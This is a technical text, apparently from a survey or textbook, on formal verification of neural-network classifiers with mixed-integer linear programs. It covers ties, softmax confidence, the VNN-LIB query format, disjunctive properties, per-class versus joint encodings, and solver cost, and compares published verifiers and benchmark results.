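For the predicted class, a verifier can leave out the softmax and compare the logits, as noted earlier. The formula for the probabilities shows why:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{e^{y_1} + \dots + e^{y_n}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class and $e^y$ rises with $y$, so the highest logit gives the highest probability.

A property about confidence does need the softmax. Dividing through by $e^{y_c}$ shows that $p_c \ge 0.9$ is equivalent to

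$$\sum_{k \ne c} e^{\,y_k - y_c} \le \tfrac19.$$

With two classes the sum has one term, and taking logarithms gives the linear condition that $y_c$ must exceed the other logit by at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With three or more classes, the condition is nonlinear and is not equivalent to any fixed minimum lead over the runner-up. For example, the logits $(3, 1, 1)$ and $(3, 1, -10)$ both give the first class a lead of 2, but its probabilities are 0.79 and 0.88 respectively.

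Kresse and colleagues avoid the problem by defining confidence as the winner's share of the total score, without exponentials. Requiring that share to exceed a threshold $\kappa$ is a linear constraint once we know the winner $c$: $y_c > \kappa\,(y_1 + \dots + y_n)$.

### Ties

Since a MILP cannot express strict inequalities such as $y_k > y_c$, the modeller has to decide what a tie means.

If a tie counts as an error, the property is $y_c > y_k$ for every wrong class $k$, and its negation is $y_k \ge y_c$ for some wrong class $k$, which the MILP expresses exactly. Troxell and colleagues follow this convention throughout. Tjeng and colleagues follow it in their verbal definition of robustness, which requires the correct label's probability to exceed all others, but their formula for a counterexample has a strict inequality and so does not count a tie as an error. A solver can only use the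 non-strict inequality, which matches the verbal definition.

If a tie counts as correct, the negation is strict, and every substitute for it has a price. Let $\eta$ be a small positive number, such as 0.001:

| Constraint or objective | What infeasibility proves | What a solution shows |
|---|---|---|
| $y_k \ge y_c$ | $c$ is always strictly ahead of $k$ | $k$ can tie with $c$ or beat it |
| $y_k \ge y_c + \eta$ | $k$ never leads by $\eta$ or more | $k$ can beat $c$ |
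| $y_k \ge y_c - \eta$ | $c$ always leads by more than $\eta$ | $k$ can come within $\eta$ of $c$, or beat it |
| maximize $y_k - y_c$ | (always feasible) | the sign of the optimum decides |

The constraint $y_k \ge y_c$ is sound, meaning that it never leads to a false proof, but its counterexample may be a tie. The constraint $y_k \ge y_c + \eta$, with $\eta > 0$, excludes ties but is unsound. For example, suppose $\eta = 0.001$, $y_c = 0$ and $y_k = 0.0005 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. Class $k$ wins for every positive $x$, but its lead is at most 0.0005, so the solver finds no counterexample. The constraint $y_k \ge y_c - \eta$ is sound and leaves room for rounding errors, but it produces more false alarms than $y_k \ge y_c$.

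Maximizing the margin $y_k - y_c$ distinguishes all the cases in exact arithmetic. A negative optimum means that $c$ always scores higher than $k$, a positive optimum gives a real error, and zero means that $k$ can tie with $c$ but never exceed it. The solver can stop early if its upper bound becomes negative or it finds a solution with a positive margin. In floating-point arithmetic, an optimum closer to zero than the solver's tolerance leaves the case undecided.

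A ReLU network can produce ties over a whole region of inputs, so ties need not be rare. If $y_c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_k = 0$, the two classes tie for every negative $x$. The predicted class there depends on how the software breaks ties. NumPy's argmax, for instance, returns the first of the tied positions.

Kresse and colleagues build a tie-break into their encoding. Class $c$ must score at least as high as every lower-numbered class and strictly higher than every higher-numbered class, so ties go to the higher number, whereas NumPy's argmax picks the lower. Because their scores are integers, they can express the strict inequality exactly. A MILP with integer scores can do the same by writing $y_c \ge y_k + 1$ for each higher-numbered class $k$.

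Ties cause more trouble with a free argmax, because the solver can choose any of the tied classes. Consider two identical networks and a region in which the predicted class changes from 1 to 2. At the boundary between these classes, their logits are equal, so the solver can select class 1 for one network and class 2 for the other, and report that identical networks disagree. Unless the selected class is required to lead the others, the MILP can therefore never prove top-1 equivalence on a region that crosses a decision boundary. One remedy is to maximize a number $s$ by which each network's selected class must lead all its other classes. For identical networks the optimum is 0, and only a positive optimum indicates real disagreement. The warehouse model minimizes cost, so the solver resolves a tie for the worst scenario in favour of the cheaper one, which can make the plan look better than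 it is.

Troxell and colleagues test existing verifiers close to a tie with their framework VeriStress-GT, which generates problems whose correct answers are known by construction. In one family of problems, they compute the smallest perturbation at which a wrong class ties with the correct one, then ask verifiers to check a slightly smaller perturbation, for example 0.999 times as large. Several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist. Over all 225 robust problems, Marabou returned five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT returned none. The smallest perturbation is itself computed by a floating-point solver, so the labels are least certain for perturbations closest to that size.

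Running the network on a reported counterexample immediately shows whether it is real, but there is no equally easy way to detect a false proof. When in doubt, it is therefore better to count ties as errors.

### Writing the query in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read problems in a common format, VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. It stores the network in one file, in the widely used ONNX format, and the property in another, in a prefix notation borrowed from logic solvers.

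Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the second version. For a network with two inputs and three classes, of which class 0 is correct, the main part of a query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.1) (<= X[1] 0.3)))

(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
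```

A query is satisfiable if some input meets all the assertions. The last line must therefore contain the negated property, and the property holds if the result is "unsatisfiable". The language has "and", "or" and six comparisons, but no "not", so the user has to apply De Morgan's laws before writing the file. Demarchi and colleagues give the example of a cruise control whose acceleration must stay between $-3$ and 1. To search for a counterexample, the user asserts that the output is below $-3$ or above 1. They describe the format in terms of "safe zones" for the output, but a user who takes this literally and asserts the safe range will get "satisfiable" from almost any working controller.

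The first version had no formal semantics that could settle such a misunderstanding. Roy and colleagues list this fault and three others: it had no formal syntax, which led solvers to accept incompatible variants; it allowed only one network with one input and one output; and it had no number types. Version 2.0 precisely defines the grammar, types and meaning of a query, and they have formalized the definitions in the proof assistant Agda.

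The types matter for ties because MILP verifiers treat networks as functions of real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can turn a narrow win into a tie or a loss. Version 2.0 explicitly permits the solver to ignore this rounding for the type `real`, but gives no such permission for a type such as `float32`. The format also distinguishes `>` from `>=`, so a query can specify how to count a tie, though a MILP verifier still has to replace `>` with one of the substitutes above.

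Queries can now refer to several networks. Previously, checking that two networks agree required merging them into one file and verifying that file, which nobody deploys. A query can also state that two networks are identical, or that they have the same structure with different weights, so that the solver can reuse bounds. The grammar has no argmax, so the user must write disagreement as "for some class $i$, $i$ has the highest score in the first network and some other class scores at least as high as $i$ in the second". For ten classes, this takes 180 comparisons.

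### Combining the answers

A verifier that checks the alternatives of an "or" one by one has to combine the results, and this step has gone wrong in practice. Troxell and colleagues also tested problems with real counterexamples, using perturbations slightly larger than the exact radius. One popular open-source verifier reported some of these networks as robust because its mixed-integer (MIP) presolve checked the alternatives in order and returned only the status of the last one.

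Suppose class 0 is correct, and class 3 can score higher than it but class 9 cannot. The routine finds the counterexample for class 3, continues to class 9, finds no solution there and reports that no counterexample exists. The fault appeared only when presolve was on and an earlier alternative had a solution but the last one did not. Troxell and colleagues withheld the verifier's name for anonymous peer review, and its developers have since corrected the fault.

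The correct rule for an "or" is:

| Results for the alternatives | Combined result |
|---|---|
| At least one has a solution | Counterexample found |
| None has a solution so far, but at least one is unresolved | Unknown |
| All are proved infeasible | Property proved |

The middle row needs as much care as the first, because a routine that returns the last status would also report a proof if the solver had timed out on class 3.

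Ordinary benchmarks are poor at exposing such faults because nobody knows the right answers in advance. According to Troxell and colleagues, the annual competition treats a problem as robust if no verifier finds a valid counterexample, so a false proof can pass unnoticed when the other tools time out. Developers can test for these faults by reordering the alternatives, which must never change a proof into a counterexample. Here, moving class 3 to the end of the list would have changed the proof into a counterexample.

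## Checking all the wrong classes: separate problems or one

A classification property fails if some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, so the solver has to search over all the wrong classes. It can solve a separate MILP for each wrong class, or one MILP in which binary variables select the winning class. A third option is to add layers to the network so that the sign of a single output indicates whether the property holds. Given enough time, all three give the same answer. They differ in how many solves they need, how tight their relaxations are, and how much the work on one class helps with the others.

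As before, $c$ is the correct class and $m_k = y_k - y_c$ is the margin of wrong class $k$. Ties count as errors, so an input is a counterexample if $m_k \ge 0$ for some $k$.

### One problem per wrong class

The separate problem for class $k$ contains the constraints for the input region and the network, plus

$$m_k \ge 0.$$

When each wrong class is checked in a separate problem, the property is a single linear inequality, so it adds no binary variables. With $n$ classes there are up to $n-1$ problems, and the search can stop at the first one with a solution.

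Much of the preparation carries over from one class to the next. Bounds on the hidden units depend only on the input region, so they can be computed once for all classes. On one MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.52 seconds per image, 3.44 on bounds and 0.08 on the MILP, so solving several MILPs instead of one would have added little time. Cuts that follow from the network's constraints alone, such as the extra inequalities for a single ReLU, are also valid for every class. The search trees don't carry over, so if nine classes all require branching on the same ReLU, the solver branches on it nine times.

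In return, each problem can use its own output constraint to narrow the search. Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between $-1$ and 1, and linear bounds for two wrong classes give

$$m_1 \le 2x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad m_2 \le -2x_1 + x_2 - 1.$$

A counterexample for class 1 needs $2x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. Since $x_2$ is at most 1, this requires $x_1 \ge 0$, which excludes half of the input region. A counterexample for class 2 needs $x_1 \le 0$. Each separate problem therefore searches only half of the region, with tighter bounds on the hidden units, while a joint problem must cover both halves. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the input region in this way, using constraints from branching as well as from the output. This reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96% on some benchmarks.

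*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) also uses separate problems. The tool looks for rules of the form "if these hidden units are active and those are not, the network predicts class $c$", and calls the verifier Marabou once for each wrong class to prove them. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region the rule covers and rechecks only the classes it has not yet ruled out, because a class the network never predicts in a region is never predicted in part of it either. Even an unfinished proof shows which wrong classes the network cannot predict in that region.

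A loop like this has to remove one class's constraint before adding the next. Gopinath and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't show this step. Taken literally, every query after the first would search for inputs where several wrong classes win at once, and could miss inputs where only one does.

### One problem with a selector for each class

The joint form puts all the wrong classes into one MILP. Let $L_k < 0$ be a proven lower bound on $m_k$, and give each wrong class a selector variable $z_k$:

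$$m_k \ge L_k(1 - z_k) \quad \text{for all } k \ne c, \qquad \sum_{k \ne c} z_k = 1, \qquad z_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

The selector that equals 1 forces its class to score at least as high as $c$, as in the counting encoding for top-$k$ robustness with $k = 1$, but the constants now bound the margins directly. Encoding the property takes $n-1$ binary variables, $n-1$ inequalities and one equation, and checking it takes only one solve. If a class's margin can never be negative, that class alone provides a counterexample and no solve is needed.

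Tjeng and colleagues use a version of this form. They encode the highest wrong logit with the max-pooling constraints and compare it with $y_c$. Eliminating that maximum leaves the selector constraints above, but with a different constant:

$$L_k = l_k - \max_{j \ne c,\,k} u_j.$$

This can be much tighter than the obvious choice, $l_k - u_c$. Suppose the correct logit lies in $[2, 10]$ and two wrong ones lie in $[0, 4]$ and $[1, 3]$. Subtracting bounds gives $L_1 = -10$ and $L_2 = -9$, but the formula gives $-3$ for both. The formula's value for class 1 is valid because, when class 2 is the highest wrong class, the constraint for class 1 only has to avoid excluding counterexamples. In such a counterexample, $y_c \le y_2 \le 3$ and $y_1 \ge 0$, so class 1 is at most 3 behind the correct class.

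When all the wrong classes are checked in one problem, they share a search tree, so each branch on a ReLU and each cut applies to every class. However, the relaxation is weaker than with separate problems.

### Three classes with numbers

Suppose there are two wrong classes. Their margins have lower bounds of $-3$ and $-4$, and a quick method gives upper bounds of $+1$ and $+0.5$, so we can't rule out either class in advance. But when we maximize each margin over the LP relaxation of the network, the maxima are $-0.2$ and $-0.3$.

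The linear relaxation of each separate problem is already infeasible. The first problem requires $m_1 \ge 0$, but $m_1$ cannot exceed $-0.2$ in the relaxation, and the second is infeasible in the same way. Solving two linear programs therefore proves the property without branching.

The joint problem contains

$$m_1 \ge -3(1-z_1), \qquad m_2 \ge -4(1-z_2), \qquad z_1 + z_2 = 1.$$

With both selectors at 0.5, the joint relaxation requires only $m_1 \ge -1.5$ and $m_2 \ge -2$. If the network's relaxation contains a point where both margins are $-1$, that point satisfies the joint relaxation even though the correct class is ahead there, so the solver has to branch. Fixing $z_1 = 1$ restores $m_1 \ge 0$, and fixing $z_1 = 0$ forces $z_2 = 1$ and restores $m_2 \ge 0$. Both branches are infeasible, so the proof takes three nodes. If the solver branches on a ReLU first, the same fractional selectors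 may recur in both branches.

Better constants can't repair this if all we know about the margins is their bounds. Eliminating the selectors leaves

$$\frac{m_1}{3} + \frac{m_2}{4} \ge -1.$$

The boundary of this region is the line through $(0, -4)$ and $(-3, 0)$. Both points satisfy the "or", so any convex region that contains all the allowed pairs must contain the segment between the two points.

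The relaxation gets weaker as the number of classes grows. With nine wrong classes and a lower bound of $-3$ on each margin, setting every selector to $\tfrac19$ requires only that each margin be at least $-2.67$, which is true of almost any output.

Two methods recover the strength of the separate problems. One gives each wrong class its own copy of all the network's variables, as in the extended formulation of a maximum. The relaxation is then infeasible whenever all the separate relaxations are, but it is $n-1$ times as large. The other method takes less computation and maximizes each margin over the LP relaxation before building the joint problem. In the example, the upper bounds fall to $-0.2$ and $-0.3$, so both classes can be dropped and no joint problem needs to be solved.

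### Turning the property into one number

Bunel and colleagues move the property into the network. A final linear layer computes the quantity that each inequality compares with zero, and max-pooling units combine the results:

$$\text{“}a > 0 \text{ or } b > 0\text{”} \iff \max(a,b) > 0,$$

$$\text{“}a > 0 \text{ and } b > 0\text{”} \iff \min(a,b) > 0, \qquad \min(a,b) = -\max(-a,-b).$$

Nested formulas become nested maxima and minima. "($a > 0$ and $b > 0$) or $d > 0$", for instance, becomes $\max(\min(a,b), d) > 0$. The extended network has a single output, and the property holds if that output is positive for every input in the region. For an unchanged class the output is

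$$s = \min_{k \ne c}\,(y_c - y_k) = -\max_{k \ne c} m_k,$$

and one MILP either minimizes $s$ or searches for an input with $s \le 0$.

Bunel and colleagues want this standard form so that one procedure can handle properties that earlier work had split into separate queries. Shmuel and Katz likewise assume a single output, since any common query can be rewritten that way. If the minimum of $s$ is positive, the property holds, and the minimum is the smallest lead of the correct class over any other. To decide only whether the property holds, branch and bound can start with 0 as the best value found so far and discard every subproblem whose lower bound is positive.

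For a MILP, this is the selector form again, because encoding the maximum introduces one binary variable per class. Its constants are slightly worse (3.5 and 5 instead of 3 and 4 in the three-class example) because the maximum must be able to reach the upper bounds of $+0.5$ and $+1$. It is useful instead for verifiers that accept only a network and a simple condition on its output.

Some of these verifiers accept ReLUs but not max-pooling. A tournament of ReLUs can compute the maximum, but the sign of $s$ needs less. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, use

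$$r = \sum_{k \ne c} \mathrm{ReLU}(m_k).$$

This sum is zero if no wrong class is ahead and positive otherwise. It needs one layer of $n-1$ ReLUs, but it treats a tie as correct. It also doesn't give the exact margin, because it adds together the leads of all the wrong classes that are ahead.

The sum also has a loose relaxation. In the example, at the point where both margins are $-1$, the triangle relaxation allows the two ReLUs to output 0.5 and 0.33, so $r$ can be 0.83 instead of 0. Proving the property takes up to five nodes, because the solver must also check the case where both ReLUs are off.

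| For 10 classes | Separate problems | Selectors or a max unit | One ReLU per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | up to 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Binary variables for the property | 0 | 9 | up to 9 |
| Bounds on hidden units | computed once, reused | shared | shared |
| Cuts from the network alone | reusable | shared | shared |
| Search tree | one per class | shared | shared |
| Best solution so far | must be passed on | shared | shared |
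| Nodes in the three-class example | 2 in total | 3 | 5 |

There seems to be no published comparison of solve times for separate and joint MILPs on the same networks with the same solver, so the choice depends on arguments like these. For a yes-or-no question with few classes left to check, separate problems are the safer default.

### Removing classes that cannot win

Whichever form we choose, it helps to first remove the wrong classes that bounds can rule out. If the upper bound on $m_k$ is negative, the score of class $k$ can never reach that of the correct class, so we can drop its separate problem or its selector. In the sum of ReLUs, the unit for such a class is stable and always outputs 0.

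Tjeng and colleagues apply their bound comparison for pooling inputs to the logits, so a wrong class also drops out if the bounds show that another wrong class always outscores it. The search loses no counterexamples, because the other class then beats $c$ whenever the removed one does. (A search for inputs that the network assigns to one particular class can use the same test.)

Comparing separate logit bounds misses many removable classes, because both logits depend on the same hidden units. Suppose the last hidden layer has two outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each between 0 and 1, and

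$$y_c = 3h_1 + 2h_2 + 1.5, \qquad y_k = 2h_1 + 3h_2.$$

The highest possible $y_k$ is 5 and the lowest possible $y_c$ is 1.5, so the separate bounds allow class $k$ to lead by 3.5. These two values would require $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 1 and 0 at the same time. Subtracting the formulas first gives

$$m_k = -h_1 + h_2 - 1.5 \le -0.5,$$

and class $k$ drops out. Bounding the margin directly is never worse, because the largest difference between two quantities cannot exceed the largest value of one minus the smallest value of the other. It need not take more work either. Testing every wrong class takes $n-1$ upper bounds on margins, whereas separate bounds on all the logits take up to $2n$ computations.

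If we compute the upper bound on $m_k$ with a linear program over the whole network, we have in effect solved the first node of the separate problem for class $k$. It is therefore sensible to try quick bounds first, then a linear program for each remaining class, and a MILP only for the classes that neither step rules out.

Tjeng and colleagues report how many of the nine wrong classes their bounds removed on average. These MNIST networks all have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. One set of weights came from training on adversarial examples, and the others from training that minimizes a bound based on linear programming:

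| Training | Largest pixel change | Classes removed | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP bound | 0.1 | 6.57 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.14 | 546 | 136 s |
| LP bound | 0.2 | 5.84 | 116 | 7.3 s |
| LP bound | 0.3 | 4.57 | 151 | 5.1 s |
| LP bound | 0.4 | 2.67 | 173 | 5.1 s |

The first two rows show only a correlation between removing more classes and taking much less time. The slower network also had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs, and looser bounds both leave more ReLUs unstable and allow fewer classes to be removed. In the last two rows, the number of removed classes falls from 4.57 to 2.67 while the time stays the same. That comparison isn't clean either, because the networks differ in their weights and in the size of the pixel change, and a larger share of the images in the last row has counterexamples. Measuring the effect would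 require running the same network on the same images with and without the removal step. Tjeng and colleagues switched off three of their other improvements one at a time, but not this one.

### Finding the nearest adversarial example

The joint form makes most sense when the goal is the smallest change that causes any mistake. For an image $x$, Tjeng and colleagues solve

$$\min\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\epsilon \le x'_j - x_j \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } j,$$

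where $x'$ must be a valid image that the network misclassifies. The selectors express the misclassification. To minimize the total change instead of the largest, we give each pixel its own variable for the size of its change. The Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic. None of these distances needs binary variables.

Suppose that for three wrong classes the nearest misclassified images are at distances 0.30, 0.05 and 0.12. Solving a separate problem for each class in this order would first compute 0.30 exactly, which is unnecessary because only the smallest distance matters. A joint solver that has found the image at 0.05 discards every subproblem whose lower bound is 0.05 or more, whichever class it belongs to, so it doesn't have to compute the exact distances for the other classes.

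Separate problems can imitate this by adding the constraint $\epsilon \le 0.05$ to every problem after the second. The constraint helps only after a good solution is found, so the order of the problems matters. Running a gradient attack first reduces the difference between solving separate problems and solving one.

An attack can also tighten the bounds on hidden units. The search for the nearest misclassified image has no fixed perturbation size, so without further information the bounds have to hold for every valid image. In one test by Tjeng and colleagues, computing bounds over all valid images instead of the permitted perturbations raised the mean time from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an initial hour to prepare the bounds. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.08, the nearest one is no farther away, so bounds for changes of up to 0.08 are enough.

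### Properties that mix "and" and "or"

The negation of "the class never changes" uses only "or". Some other negations mix "or" with "and" at several levels. Roy and colleagues let users nest the two to any depth in VNN-LIB 2.0, but Afzal and colleagues observe that most leading verifiers are optimized for conditions that contain only one of the two.

In a MILP, selectors handle the nesting exactly. For "($v_1 \le 0$ and $v_2 \le 0$) or ($v_3 \le 0$ and $v_4 \le 0$)", two selectors with $z_1 + z_2 = 1$ are enough:

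$$v_1 \le u_1(1-z_1), \quad v_2 \le u_2(1-z_1), \quad v_3 \le u_3(1-z_2), \quad v_4 \le u_4(1-z_2).$$

If a formula has several "or"s that must all hold, each gets its own set of selectors.

Other tools, such as DNNV by Shriver and colleagues, rewrite the formula. DNNV expands the negated property into an "or" of "and"s and creates a separate problem for each alternative. It then appends two layers to the network, one with a ReLU for each inequality and one that adds up their outputs. The sum is zero exactly when all the inequalities hold. In one of their examples, a clothing classifier that predicts "coat" must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker". The negation is a single alternative with ten inequalities, nine to make "coat" win and one to put "sneaker" ahead of "pullover".

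α,β-CROWN works from the property itself instead of its negation (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). It rewrites the property as an "and" of "or"s and certifies each "or" separately, while keeping all the unfinished pieces of the input region on one stack. When the property is that the class stays the same, each "or" has one condition, $y_c > y_k$, so this amounts to separate problems that share a GPU.

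When "or" joins several conditions, α,β-CROWN bounds them in parallel and accepts a piece of the input region once the bounds show that one condition holds throughout that piece. The region may need to be split first. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, "$x > 0$ or $0.1 - x > 0$" is always true, but neither condition holds on the whole interval. After a split at 0.05, one condition holds on each piece, since $0.1 - x$ is positive on the left and $x$ is positive on the right.

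By De Morgan's laws, each "or" that α,β-CROWN certifies is the negation of one alternative that DNNV would solve, so both tools face the same growth when they expand a formula. Consider a relaxed top-5 property for ten classes: for at least one $k$ from 1 to 5, the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes stays the same. It fails if, for every $k$, some class outside the original top $k$ overtakes one inside. Written like this, the negation has five "or"s with 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 inequalities, or 95 in total. Expanding it means choosing one inequality from each "or", which gives

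$$9 \cdot 16 \cdot 21 \cdot 24 \cdot 25 = 1{,}814{,}400$$

alternatives before any simplification. A MILP can keep the compact version with 95 selectors.

Marabou avoids the expansion because it accepts an "or" as a constraint. Its *Disjunction Constraint Example* restricts every pixel of an MNIST image to 0 or 1 by passing the solver a list of two alternatives for each pixel.

### Any formula as ReLU layers

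Afzal and colleagues also avoid the expansion, but without depending on a particular solver. They translate the whole negated property into ReLU layers, so any verifier only has to check one inequality on one output.

The difficulty is that sums of ReLUs represent "and" and "or" in opposite ways. For an "and" of conditions $v_i \le 0$, the sum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)$ is zero when the formula is true. For an "or", a positive sum means true. To feed one into the other, the construction subtracts the first sum from a constant, with a small tolerance $\eta > 0$. If a formula is an "or" of "and"s, and the $j$-th "and" has $q$ conditions, the layers compute

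$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{q} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(v_i + \frac{\eta}{q}\right), \qquad O = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(2\eta - A_j).$$

If all the conditions of the $j$-th "and" hold, each term of $A_j$ is at most $\eta/q$, so $A_j \le \eta$ and $O \ge \eta$. Every real counterexample gives $O \ge \eta$, so proving that $O < \eta$ on the whole input region proves the property. Deeper formulas repeat the same two steps, and the number of added units grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

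The converse does not hold. In the formula with four conditions above, if $\eta = 0.2$, $v_1 = 0.05$, $v_2 = -1$ and $v_3 = v_4 = 1$, neither "and" is true, but $A_1 = 0.15$ and $O = 0.25$, so the verifier reports a false counterexample. Afzal and colleagues prove that such a point violates the inequalities by at most $2\eta$ when the formula is an "or" of "and"s. They used $\eta = 0.0001$ and found no false counterexamples in their experiments. An even smaller $\eta$ is risky because it would approach the verifier's numerical precision. There is no reason to use this approximation with a MILP solver, since two selectors encode the same formula exactly, while the layers need six ReLUs.

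### Properties about confidence

Afzal and colleagues designed the translation for properties that involve confidence, the softmax probability of a class. One property allows low-confidence mistakes. Another requires the confidence in the correct class to stay above a threshold. In their example, a small perturbation to an image of a ship lowers the network's confidence from 96.17% to 22.21% without changing the predicted class. A third property limits how far the confidence may move in either direction.

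Since confidence is not piecewise linear, they replace each condition on it by a condition on the lead over the runner-up. For a threshold $\tau$, written as a fraction, and $n$ classes:

| Condition on the lead | What it guarantees | With $\tau = 0.9$, $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| less than $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ | confidence below $\tau$ | lead below 2.20 |
| more than $\ln\frac{(n-1)\tau}{1-\tau}$ | confidence above $\tau$ | lead above 4.39 |

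The first row gives the highest possible confidence for that lead, which occurs when the runner-up is the only competitor. The second gives the lowest, which occurs when all the other classes tie with the runner-up. Both conditions are sound for proofs, but neither is exact. If a user asks for mistakes with at least 90% confidence, the verifier may return one with only 50% confidence.

For a threshold $\tau$ above 50%, the negation of "no confident mistakes" is that some wrong class leads every other class by at least $\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. With ten classes, there are nine wrong classes to check, each with nine inequalities, so separate MILPs can handle them without added layers.

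### What happened on 8,870 benchmarks

Afzal and colleagues tested these properties on 8,870 benchmarks, which they built using networks and images from the annual verification competition. The networks ranged from an MNIST network with 512 ReLUs to an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters.

To compare encodings, they gave Marabou each property twice, once as direct constraints and once as added layers. With the layers, Marabou timed out less often and solved faster. This comparison covers only three small, fully connected MNIST networks, because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger ones. α,β-CROWN with added layers did even better, but that result compares two verifiers as well as two encodings. They could not test direct constraints in α,β-CROWN because, they say, it has no interface for such properties. The tutorial by Li and colleagues now documents one, so that test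 should be possible.

Ignoring low-confidence mistakes made verification easier on MNIST, where no problem timed out once the confidence threshold exceeded 80%. The threshold made no difference on a set of traffic-sign networks, which make their mistakes with near certainty. Even when only mistakes with very high confidence counted, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of 45 problems and timed out on the other three.

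Mixed formulas were harder. These are the results for 305 problems on CIFAR-10, with top-$k$ properties for $k = 2$:

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The class never changes | 72.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| The top-2 set never changes | 45.2% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| The top class or the top-2 set stays the same | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| The same, within groups of similar classes | 53.1% | 9.5% | 37.4% |

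The last two properties are true whenever the first is, so the verifier should have proved them for at least 72.1% of the problems. It proved the third for only 51.5%, so it timed out on at least 63 problems where it had already proved the first, stronger property. Afzal and colleagues suggest that combining "and" and "or" makes these formulas harder. For such a property, it is worth first trying to prove that the class never changes, and using the full formula only for the images where that proof fails.

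## What the constructions cost inside a solver

A small image classifier shows how the encodings add up. Its convolution produces a 16×16 grid, and each of the 256 outputs passes through a ReLU. Max-pooling over 64 non-overlapping 2×2 windows shrinks the grid to 8×8. A residual block with 128 ReLUs computes 64 values and adds them to the 64 pooled ones, and a linear layer turns the sums into ten logits.

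### Counting one network

These are the sizes before bounds remove any stable units. Affine expressions don't count as variables.

| | Separate ReLUs and pooling | ReLUs, then tournaments | Merged, with selectors | Merged, as tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary variables, convolution and pooling | 256 + 256 | 256 + 192 | 320 | 256 |
| Binary variables, residual block | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
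| Binary variables, total | 640 | 576 | 448 | 384 |
| Continuous variables | 448 | 576 | 192 | 384 |
| Inequalities | 2,048 | 2,304 | 1,152 | 1,536 |
| Equations | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Settings of the binary variables | $2^{512}$ | $2^{576}$ | about $2^{277}$ | $2^{384}$ |

Both merged versions compute $\max(0, f_1, \dots, f_4)$ for each window, where the $f_i$ are the convolution's outputs. The first uses five selectors per window, and the second a tournament of four ReLUs. The shortcut adds no binary variables in any column. Putting all the wrong classes into one problem adds nine binary variables, nine inequalities and one equation, while giving each wrong class its own problem adds one inequality to each.

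The last two columns show why fewer binary variables need not mean a faster solve. The merged tournaments use 64 fewer binary variables than the selectors but have about $2^{107}$ times as many settings, because each group of five selectors has five settings, whereas four independent ReLUs have 16. Numbering the five alternatives with three bits and leaving the selectors continuous would lower the total to 320 binary variables without changing the number of settings or the relaxation.

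Bounds can also change the ranking. These are the binary variables for one window, assuming that the ranges of the remaining inputs overlap:

| Convolution outputs in the window | Separate | ReLUs, then tournament | Merged, selectors | Merged, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four unstable | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Two unstable, two always negative | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| All four always positive | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

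In the last row every ReLU is stable, so merging saves nothing.

### Why the search tree matters more

Even the number of unstable units is a poor predictor of the amount of branching. Tjeng and colleagues recorded how many search-tree nodes their solver explored for each image. The first five networks below classify MNIST digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and the last is their CIFAR-10 residual network.

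| Network | Training | Unstable ReLUs | Mean nodes | Most nodes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 400 units | adversarial examples | 55 | 87 | 103,481 | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional, 4,804 units | LP bound | 121 | 1.9 | 1,387 | 3.5 s |
| Fully connected, 500 units | semidefinite bound | 298 | 4,641 | 29,887 | 312 s |
| Convolutional, 48,064 units | LP bound | 312 | 8.2 | 20,784 | 46 s |
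| Convolutional, 4,804 units | adversarial examples | 546 | 750 | 50,360 | 136 s |
| Residual, 107,496 units | LP bound | 1,906 | 41 | 5,022 | 15 s |

Two of these networks have about 300 unstable ReLUs, but one needed on average more than 500 times as many nodes as the other. The true ratio is larger, since the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images for the harder network. Training with an LP bound favours tight relaxations, and the networks trained that way needed little branching. The node counts also have a long tail that the means don't show. On the smallest network, the median image needed no branching, but the worst one needed over 100,000 nodes.

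Troxell and colleagues built problems that separate size from difficulty. In one family, the first part of the network has a constant output over the whole input region, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily large without changing the answer. Four of the five verifiers they tested solved all five such problems in under six seconds on average. Another family contains pairs of unstable ReLUs in which at least one is active at every input. The network then combines the pairs using pairwise maxima and minima, written as ReLUs. PyRAT solved all 14 of these in 21 seconds on average, whereas Marabou solved two. Neither is a plain MILP verifier, but a MILP relaxation that treats the ReLUs separately misses the same link between the two ReLUs in each pair.

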